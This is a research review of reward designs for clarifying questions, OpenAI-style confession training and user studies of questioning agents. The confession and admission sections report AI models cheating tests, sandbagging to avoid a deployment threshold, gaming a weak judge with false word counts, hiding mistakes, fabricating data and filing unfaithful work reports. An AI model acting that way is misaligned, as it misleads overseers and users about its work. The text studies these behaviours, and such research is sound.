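Several teams have trained models with rewards for asking good questions. Some reward a question for matching a list of missing details, and others reward it for what the user's reply contributes.

### Rewards based on a list of missing details

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on HiL-Bench tasks, which lack facts the agent can get only by asking. They judged Ask-F1 too sparse a signal to train on directly, so they rewarded each question separately. A question that targeted a blocker earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the run, the model also earned the share of blockers it had found, such as 0.75 for three out of four. The reward did not depend on whether the finished work was correct.

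The team trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The table gives Ask-F1 on the test tasks.

| Test tasks | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training on the same kind of task also raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs, from 11% to 24% on SQL (about four more of the 30 test tasks) and from 1% to 7% on software (about two more of 30). The gains are small, but the training reward did not score the work itself.

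A little under half of the improvement in Ask-F1 carried over to the other kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. However, tasks of both kinds always hide three to five facts behind the same tool, so the model may partly have learned to expect missing facts. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing would help settle this.

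The training reward discourages uncertain questions less than Ask-F1 does. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, for a total of 0.55. A question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker. That threshold stays the same as the agent improves, whereas under Ask-F1 it rises to 45% for an agent that scores 90%.

As with Ask-F1, a revealing question about a blocker earns the same reward as a neutral one. If the README specifies which exporter to edit, the model loses 0.1 for any question about the exporter, revealing or neutral, but loses nothing for editing the PDF exporter without asking. This reward gives the model no more incentive to read the README than to guess.

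Zhao and colleagues penalized answering too soon. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on conversations like those in AskBench, where the model must resolve a list of checkpoints before it answers. On every turn before the last, a question about some of the checkpoints earned 0.8 and a question about all of them earned 1. A question about none of them lost 0.8, and answering instead of asking lost 2. On the last turn, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost 1, and another question lost 2.

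One version of the model trained on prompts with missing information, and another on prompts in which the user makes false claims. In the table, a needless question is one the model asks after it has resolved every checkpoint.

| Test | Model | Correct answers | All checkpoints resolved | Conversations with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
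| Missing information | Trained on missing information | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Missing information | Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |
| False claims | Before training | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| False claims | Trained on missing information | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| False claims | Trained on false claims | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

Both versions improved a great deal. On the false-claims test, the version trained on false claims resolved the most checkpoints, but it gave fewer correct answers than the version trained on missing information and asked needless questions in nearly half of its conversations. The reward may have encouraged these questions because, as written, it gives credit for a question about a checkpoint even if the model has already resolved it, and it deducts 2 for any answer before the last turn.

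The trained models also asked questions about requests that needed no clarification. On another benchmark, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the two trained versions answered 62.5% and 50% directly. Both figures are multiples of one eighth, so the test may have included only eight clear requests.

The false claims here come from the user. If the model asked a question based on its own false belief, the reward would treat it like any other question, adding 0.8 or more if it addressed a checkpoint and deducting 0.8 if it didn't.

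### A simulated user who answers everything

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a written statement of what the user wants rather than a list of missing details, which takes work to prepare. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. The reward is how much the question and reply raise the probability the model gives to the user's true goal, measured as the average change in log probability per token. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero.

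In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. If the model asks the customer to confirm the grey pair, the customer says yes and the question earns −0.05. If it asks how the customer will pay, the customer gives the gift card number and the question earns 0.65.

In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, training led the model to repeat generic questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its goal. These questions earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex cases that called for precise details. The researchers give no figures for this failure. To address it, they made the simulated user stricter during training, so that it answered generic questions with replies like "No, that's all."

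In the simple model of incentives, this is the case where q, the chance that a vague question repairs a false assumption, is at least as high as the chance that a specific question does. An agent then prefers vague questions even without a penalty for revealed mistakes, and a penalty would only strengthen that preference.

A strict simulated user lowers q, which makes specific questions worth asking. But the designers are choosing q instead of measuring it. A real user who is asked "Can you tell me more about the export?" might well mention the CSV, so a model trained with a strict user could learn to avoid a question that works.

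The questioner trained with the stricter user raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked only 1.2 questions per task. The tests used the ordinary cooperative user.

Deng and colleagues also tried a reward based on how highly a judge model ranked each question. On retail tasks, the kind used in training, both this reward and the information-based one raised one agent's success rate from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, the judge-based reward lowered it from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the information-based reward raised it to 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, but the drop is a reason to be wary of rewarding questions for how good they look to a judge model.

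### When a reply is informative because the agent was wrong

Rewarding questions for the information they obtain creates a problem when a question exposes a mistaken assumption. If an agent was sure the user meant the PDF, the reply "I meant the CSV" is very informative, so the agent's misunderstanding could increase its reward.

How training rewards a question that exposes a model's mistaken assumption depends on the baseline. Deng and colleagues use the model's belief before the question as the baseline and compare it with the model's belief after the exchange. Their training algorithm then compares several questions that the model tries at the same point in a conversation, so their shared baseline cancels out. A revealing question and a neutral one that draw the same reply should therefore earn about the same reward.

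Li and colleagues use a different baseline in their method, CIGAsk. A fixed copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

The question stays in the conversation whether or not the reply is included, so its wording can affect the baseline. Suppose the user wants the CSV exporter and the agent asks, "Which exporter do you mean?" The fixed model might give the CSV a probability of 50% without the reply and 95% with it, a gain of ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64. If the agent instead asks, "Above or below the total on the PDF?", the question makes the PDF seem likely, and the fixed model might give the CSV only 10% without the reply. If the user's correction raises this to 95%, the gain is 2.25,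 which CIGAsk caps at 2. The agent that misunderstood gets about three times as much credit, although both agents end up with the same information.

With these numbers, the credit works like the bonus b for staged mistakes, because a model could earn more by proposing an interpretation that it expects the user to reject. Li and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and most of their sample questions are neutral, such as "Which period are you asking about?" The strategy is also risky, because if the user overlooks the mistake and types "below", the PDF seems even more likely and the gain turns negative.

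CIGAsk combines this credit with a reward for the accuracy of the final answer and a reward based on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request. If a dataset labelled the invoice request clear because the README settles it, the model would lose 0.3 for any question about the exporter, even if the question revealed a mistake.

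Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions about financial tables. The next table shows the effect of removing each reward. Answer quality is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the model's answers and the correct ones on requests where the model asked a question first.

| Rewards used | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.77 |
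| No information credit | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| No reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.73 |

The labels helped the model most in learning when to ask, and the information credit made its questions more useful. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The quality of the replies also matters. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, its reply matched the user's intent in only one of eight cases the team checked. The model trained with this simulated user asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests.

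### Comparing a question with no question

A user's reply can be informative without helping the agent with its task. *CLEAT* gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, while asking when the user must arrive might.

*CLEAT* therefore measures what a question adds to the result. The agent continues several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the user first answers a chosen question. In the others the agent continues without that question, though it may still ask its own. The question's value is the average task score with it minus the average score without it.

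Suppose the agent is about to edit the PDF exporter. If it would otherwise finish that edit and fail, a question that reveals the CSV is worth as much as completing the task. The question is worth nothing, however surprising the reply, if the agent would have opened the README a few steps later and corrected itself. This method credits a revealing question only when the mistake would have done harm. It does not penalize avoidable mistakes, because an agent that never opens the README benefits from asking.

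The training method gives an agent no incentive to do worse on its own just to make its questions look valuable. This follows from a proof in the paper that the average update at a given point in a conversation matches the update from training on the task score alone. The proof leaves out two standard adjustments that stabilize training.

With Qwen3-4B, *CLEAT* had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method and 43.8% for a reward based on Deng and colleagues' approach. The value of a question also changes as the agent learns. When the component that predicts this value stopped updating early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings tested.

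These results provide little evidence about how to word a question, because a fixed component turns a topic, such as a travel date or a budget, into the question that the method evaluates. The method also has to replay the same conversation several times, which is easy with a simulated user but difficult with a real one.

### A flat price for every question

The simplest reward subtracts the same amount for every question and otherwise depends on the result. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses this kind of reward in a shopping task. A user refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the agent must work out which one. It sees a list of candidates and may ask about up to three attributes, such as brand or price. A correct choice adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. This matches the simple model with L =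 1, c = 0.1 and no penalty for a revealed mistake. Asking raises the expected reward if the agent's best guess is less than 95% likely to be right and the reply would identify the item.

An untrained Qwen2.5-7B, told only that it was a shopping assistant, did worse than a policy that never asked questions. It chose correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for that policy, and its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584. Reward deductions for its questions accounted for about 0.08 of that gap. It asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to help, such as adding an item to the cart, so a grader who only counted questions would have given it credit for useless ones.

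The researchers then trained the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and always asked the most useful question, which raised the model's reward to 0.938. Further reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm, did not improve on that. In one of five GRPO runs, the model largely stopped asking second questions, and its reward fell to 0.881. Only about 9% of the test cases call for more than one question, so the effect on the average was modest. If questions that reveal a mistake are also rare, a model could stop asking them without much change in its overall reward.

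The best reinforcement learning method reached 0.940. It froze the model that wrote the questions and trained only a small component that chose between asking and answering. The five runs agreed on nearly every case.

The shopping task, AskBench and CIGAsk all end when the model gives its answer, but a real user can often object afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes an assistant that takes this into account. It needs no training, and it often acts first when later corrections are easy to make. On household planning tasks where corrections were not possible, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

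### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the penalty for questions that reveal a mistaken assumption. Their rewards depend on a question's topic, the penalty for asking it or the effect of the reply, and none has a separate term for a false belief in the question's wording. CIGAsk's baseline can raise the reward for a question that contains such a belief, but this is a side effect.

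In the closest test, Li and colleagues set the reward for knowing when to ask at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model asked about 68%, 87% and 79% of ambiguous requests, respectively. A larger reward did not always produce more questions, although single training runs can't show whether the drop at 0.5 was real. Zhao and colleagues did not test other values for their rewards.

A direct experiment would use tasks with a misleading clue, such as a file name that suggests the PDF exporter, and include a README that corrects the clue in only some of them. Researchers could train separate copies of a model with different penalties for revealing a mistake, then count how often each copy reads the README, asks a question that reveals its assumption, asks a vague question or guesses. The simulated user would need to answer vague questions about as helpfully as real people do, because those answers affect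 how large the penalty must be before a model starts asking vague questions.

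## Training that rewards admitting a fault

Researchers have tested a reward for admitting mistakes, though they applied it to finished work and not to questions. Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then write a separate report on how well the answer followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method and calls the report a confession. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and it doesn't change the answer's reward. This is close to recording a misunderstanding and its disclosure separately and basing a separate reward on each.

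### How the training works

After the model answers, the developer instructs it to write the confession. The model lists everything the answer should have achieved, including aims the request only implied, and judges whether the answer met each one. It then lists any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score never changes the reward for the answer. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, this exercise replaced ordinary training 25% of the time.

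A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore earns one reward for the cheating and another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line that pays callers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they took. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people who report themselves still pay a reduced sanction. The cheating AI is not penalized, so the charge m in the simple model of incentives is zero. Staging a mistake also earns no bonus, because an accurate report of success can score as well as an accurate report of failure.

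The judge rewards an account that the evidence supports. It doesn't need to know whether the answer really complied, so developers can use the method on any training task. OpenAI points out that if developers always knew whether an answer complied, they could penalize violations directly. But if they used the confessions to train away the bad behaviour, they would favour models that misbehave and don't confess, as well as models that behave.

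### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as making up facts or cheating. On average across the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. The share of faults that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in 10% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 44% of its faults.

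*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. The table shows the combined results of five tests for hallucination (invented facts) as shares of all responses. The four figures add up to 95.3%.

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
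| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed in about 21% of the responses that contained none, and more than one confession in five was false. An evaluator who counted confessions would overestimate how often the model hallucinated.

Other models make false admissions too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions to traits nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may be true, since a model can invent citations without being trained to. Still, an evaluator should check an agent's admission against the transcript before recording a misunderstanding.

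Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to call the behaviour a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. That could reflect greater honesty or simply a more thorough check of the answer.

Results worsened on one test, which checked for deliberate underperformance. The prompt included a warning that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the missed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. An admission about the invoice task could be similarly incomplete if the agent said it had edited the wrong exporter but not whether it had read the README.

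### Why an honest confession can be easier to write

Training could in principle teach the model to fool the judge in its confession as well as in its answer. Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to earn more reward, and they illustrate why with a hard programming task. Suppose a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more reward on average. Suppose a false confession would also fool the judge half the time. An honest confession can point to the lines of code that contain the trick, which are easy to find and check. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, it earns more reward than the false one.

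An experiment with word counts supports the argument. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a specified number of words, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. Over the same training, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

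In OpenAI's published example, the model noted while planning the letter that it would only approximate the counts, so it had good reason to suspect a failure and could check by counting. The argument is weaker for subtle faults. If the judge is more likely to misunderstand a true explanation of the fault than to notice that the explanation is missing, the model gets more reward by leaving the fault out.

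### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to fail to confess when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This matters for revealing questions because a mistaken assumption is this kind of confusion.

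The argument for honesty only works if the model can choose between a true confession and a false one. An agent that edits the PDF exporter without any doubts has no such choice, and sincerely writes that it has added the discount to the invoice export as requested. A judge that doesn't know which exporter the user meant may find this report complete and well supported, and reward it. Training would then reinforce a false report even though the agent never lied. The 4.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would admit to a mistaken assumption in ordinary work.

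The confession might still expose the mistake, because it begins with a list of what the answer should have achieved. If the agent writes "Add a discount field to the PDF exporter: fully complied", the user can see the error immediately. Like a revealing question, that line shows what the agent believes even if the agent doesn't doubt it. If the agent writes "invoice export" instead, the user can't see the error. OpenAI measured whether the model admitted to bad behaviour, so it didn't count mistakes that a reader could spot in a confession even though the model hadn't admitted them.

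Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly confess a problem when asked but not volunteer one that nobody thought to ask about. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, shows how large that difference can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read logs in which an agent had sent a broad data query that never returned. The user then asked something that only the missing data could answer. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, and it said yes for all 110 logs.

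In the main experiment, the model answered the user's question for 100 of these logs and added a structured record with a section for unresolved matters. The answer did not mention the missing data in 70 cases, and the record did not mention it in any of those 70. This suggests that a model given a general invitation to list problems can leave out ones that a specific question would reveal. The experiment does not test OpenAI's method, because Rocchia had not trained the model to write these records and the model wrote each one in the same output as its answer.

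A user's challenge can also prompt a check that the agent should have made earlier. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was repairing a database and reported that its change would ensure that the missing tables existed. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and objected. The agent examined its code again only after this objection, and discovered that the code was discarding every database command. It may not have known about the fault until then, so it may have had nothing to admit when it made its report.

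Yang and colleagues found that 37% of 435 reports by coding agents contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also built a detector that compares a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A detector like this might catch the PDF mistake if the agent had opened the README and the record included the line about the retired exporter. If both exporters were in use, nothing in the record would contradict the agent's assumption.

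Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that admitting a failure involves several steps, including checking the answer, starting a report and completing the admission. On a grid puzzle, models rarely checked their answers or concluded that they had failed until the team added examples of checking to the training. Training a model to check its work may therefore help with mistaken assumptions more than rewarding it for admitting faults.

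### When only the result earns a reward

Ordinary training doesn't reliably lead models to disclose their mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

Feng and colleagues studied how often models admit failure when training rewards only correct solutions. They started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to report failures, and trained it 20 separate times on arithmetic puzzles. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the remaining failures, the models either ended without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct.

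Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers during training could change how often a model admitted failure. The team reduced this variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty cut the standard deviation of admission rates from 0.189 to 0.089 but also lowered the share of puzzles solved. Some other model families varied less even without the penalty.

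These results mean that if an evaluator scores only finished work, two agents with similar scores may differ greatly in what they tell the user. Questions may be less prone to this drift because useful ones raise the score, but their wording could still drift if neutral and revealing questions lead to equally good work.

Feng and colleagues also tested a direct reward for admitting failure on coding tasks. The reward increased admissions while the model still sometimes made them, but could not bring them back once the model had stopped, a limit that also applies to rewards for questions.

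### How confessing differs from asking

If the agent admits that it edited the PDF exporter only after doing so, the user has to ask for the work again. A question before the edit could have prevented this. Late corrections can take a lot of effort. Yang and colleagues examined cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted a problem. On average, dealing with the problem took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time.

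A developer can request a confession after every answer, and it takes none of the user's time unless the user has to read it. The agent doesn't need to suspect that anything is wrong, whereas it usually asks a question because it has some doubt. A question about another matter can still reveal the mistaken assumption by accident.

The rewards are also harder to separate for a clarifying question than for a confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't affect that work. OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both, so confession training could in theory change the answers even though the rewards are separate. An adapter couldn't isolate a clarifying question in this way, because the question is useful only if it changes the work.

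An evaluator could still use part of the method by asking the agent to report its assumptions before it starts work. The reward would depend on how accurately the report described what the agent was relying on, whether or not those assumptions were true. An agent that was sure the user meant the PDF exporter could earn full marks for writing "I take the invoice export to mean the PDF exporter", and the user could correct the agent before it changed any files.

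The user would have to read such a list, and an agent might bury the important assumption among trivial ones. Scoring the list would also take extra work, because once the user corrects the agent, the finished edit no longer shows what the agent had assumed. The evaluator would need a second run that continues without the correction.

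## How users respond to agents that ask

Developers often train assistants on people's preferences. Annotators read a conversation and pick the best of several candidate replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they picked. Clarifying questions tend to do badly in these comparisons because annotators see them next to answers that look complete.

### Judging a question by what follows it

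In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that judging responses before the conversation continues teaches models to pick one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer it. They proposed that annotators finish the exchange first. Each annotator answers every clarifying question according to what they had in mind, reads the model's next reply, and prefers the initial response that led to the result they wanted. The response that satisfies the most annotators wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so the model does not learn to ask needlessly.

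In the invoice example, suppose half of the users want the CSV exporter edited and half want the PDF exporter edited. Editing either one without asking satisfies half of them, while a question that gets each user to state their choice satisfies everyone. A revealing question does as well as a neutral one, provided the users who want the CSV say so. Now suppose the README settles the matter and everyone wants the CSV. An agent that edits the CSV exporter immediately ties with one that asks about the PDF and accepts the correction, and the tie goes to the agent that didn't ask. The rule therefore penalizes an avoidable question without anyone having to judge what the agent believed. The agent that asks still scores higher than one that immediately edits the PDF exporter.

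Zhang and colleagues designed the method for human annotators but tested it with simulated ones. They took short factual questions, many with several accepted answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user intended. A language model that knew the intended answer replied to the clarifying questions. The table shows how well three small open models then matched users' expected answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

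| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks; no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks; trained on judgments of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks; trained on the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask; trained on the final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

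Judging clarifying questions by the final answer added 4 to 6 points compared with judging the questions alone. But part of the benefit of asking may come from the simulated user, who knows the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include useful hints. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer.

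The models that could choose whether to ask were much less successful. Llama 2's decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions.

*CLEAT* applies the same principle, and it also uses simulated users and checks the result automatically. Human annotators would have to notice errors in the final answer themselves, and answering an agent's questions seems to make people check its answer less carefully.

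### Satisfied users and unchecked answers

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant. Each person worked through three of six scenarios, such as buying a smart lock, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each scenario involved three smaller decisions, each with a fixed requirement and a preference left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

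Half of the participants received the assistant's answer immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's answer followed their choices. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that participants could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing them with the answer.

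| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

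All six differences are statistically significant, though the difference in satisfaction only narrowly so. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones. People who had answered the agent's questions were therefore more willing to accept both kinds of answer, but they told them apart about as well as the others did.

Participants who answered questions accepted more faulty answers, mostly when the error concerned a decision the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers in those cases and 43% when the error concerned the decision the assistant had not asked about, which was close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions. They were also less likely to identify the error in a written request for changes when a question had covered that decision (23% against 37%).

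Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make a decision feel settled, or people may be less critical of a paragraph that follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always used the preferences it asked about.

User approval is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has repaired a misunderstanding. The assistant that asked questions broke requirements as often as the one that didn't, yet its users were more satisfied. Some of that satisfaction was deserved, since its answers fitted people's preferences better and requests to change a preference fell from 19% to 11% of answers.

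Suppose the user in the invoice example types "I meant the CSV", and the agent edits the right exporter but calculates the discount after tax, although the request said to calculate it before tax. The user has just seen the agent accept a correction and may not check the calculation. A user who overlooked the word "PDF" and answered "below" may also approve the result. An evaluator would have to test the CSV export to find out whether the question cleared up the misunderstanding.

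Each question in the experiment offered two reasonable options, and none revealed a mistaken assumption. The errors came later, in the answers. A question that plainly shows a misreading might make users more watchful, or correcting it might reassure them that the agent now understands. Participants also had nothing at stake, and might have checked more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

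### Real customers and simulated ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents. The people and the models dealt with the same agent, powered by GPT-5.2, and three different people attempted each task.

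Afterwards, participants rated the number of clarifying questions as too few, about right or too many, and the effort of answering them as low, medium or high. They also rated the agent's efficiency, its overall performance and whether they would use it again. These ratings were nearly the same whether or not the conversation passed the benchmark's automatic check, so a rating of "about right" for the number of questions was little indication that the agent had passed.

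People's judgments of success also often disagreed with the check. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. The check was sometimes wrong, since it requires an exact match with an expected database and can reject a valid alternative, and later audits found errors in some of the benchmark's tasks. But evaluators can't assume that either measure can replace the other.

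When GPT-5.1 simulated users, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-level scale. A developer who relied on such ratings to decide how many questions users will tolerate might therefore allow too many, although neither rating is directly about the questions.

The simulated users also made the agent's work easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users tended to give more details at the start and write fuller replies. Of people's messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". A person might therefore answer the question about the total on the PDF with just "below", whereas a simulated user that restates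 its whole request would probably mention the CSV.

Real customers could be blunter about mistakes than GPT-4o was when it played the customer. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, one person told it so and later repeated "Wrong reservation" twice. On the same task, GPT-4o apologized for the confusion and told the agent to add bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. This is only one example, and the study's counts of frustration and accusation cover all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent.

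This is compatible with *From Questions to Decisions*, in which people left out the correcting fact far more often than an ordinary simulated user did, because a person can object to a mistake without supplying the right information. A user who replies "Wrong reservation" tells the agent that its assumption is false but not which booking to use. To test a revealing question fairly, evaluators should therefore let the agent ask a follow-up question before they decide whether the repair failed.

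Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. *SWE-Together* had more success by basing its simulated user on recorded coding sessions. Human annotators could not reliably tell the resulting conversations from real ones. But the simulated user cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn, as developers often do.

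### Questions and interruptions in everyday coding

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

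The next table gives the most common reasons, which Claude identified from 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
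| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These categories do not show which questions rested on a mistake. "Above or below the total on the PDF?" would probably count as offering a choice between approaches, as would a sensible question about two workable designs. The largest category of interruptions also mixes those that supply facts the agent could not have known with those that correct its errors. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

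A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean more misunderstandings. Experienced users interrupted more often, but they also let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Someone who approves every action can reject a wrong edit before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found fewer questions in almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies cover different users and periods. They may also count questions differently, since *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification uses a special tool for asking the user, and an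 agent can also ask in an ordinary message.

Users objected much more often after the agent had finished a turn. In about 46% of their prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model classified the prompts. Many of these objections concern bugs rather than misunderstandings, but some show a misreading, as when a user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field.

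Users also often interrupted when the agent showed them a plan. Presenting a finished plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it accounted for only 0.1% of all tool calls. The figures don't show how many of these plans contained a mistake or how many users had changed their minds.

### When developers correct a misunderstanding

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for misunderstandings, which they identified by looking for cases where a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. Some of the sessions came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. A second pass removed cases that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

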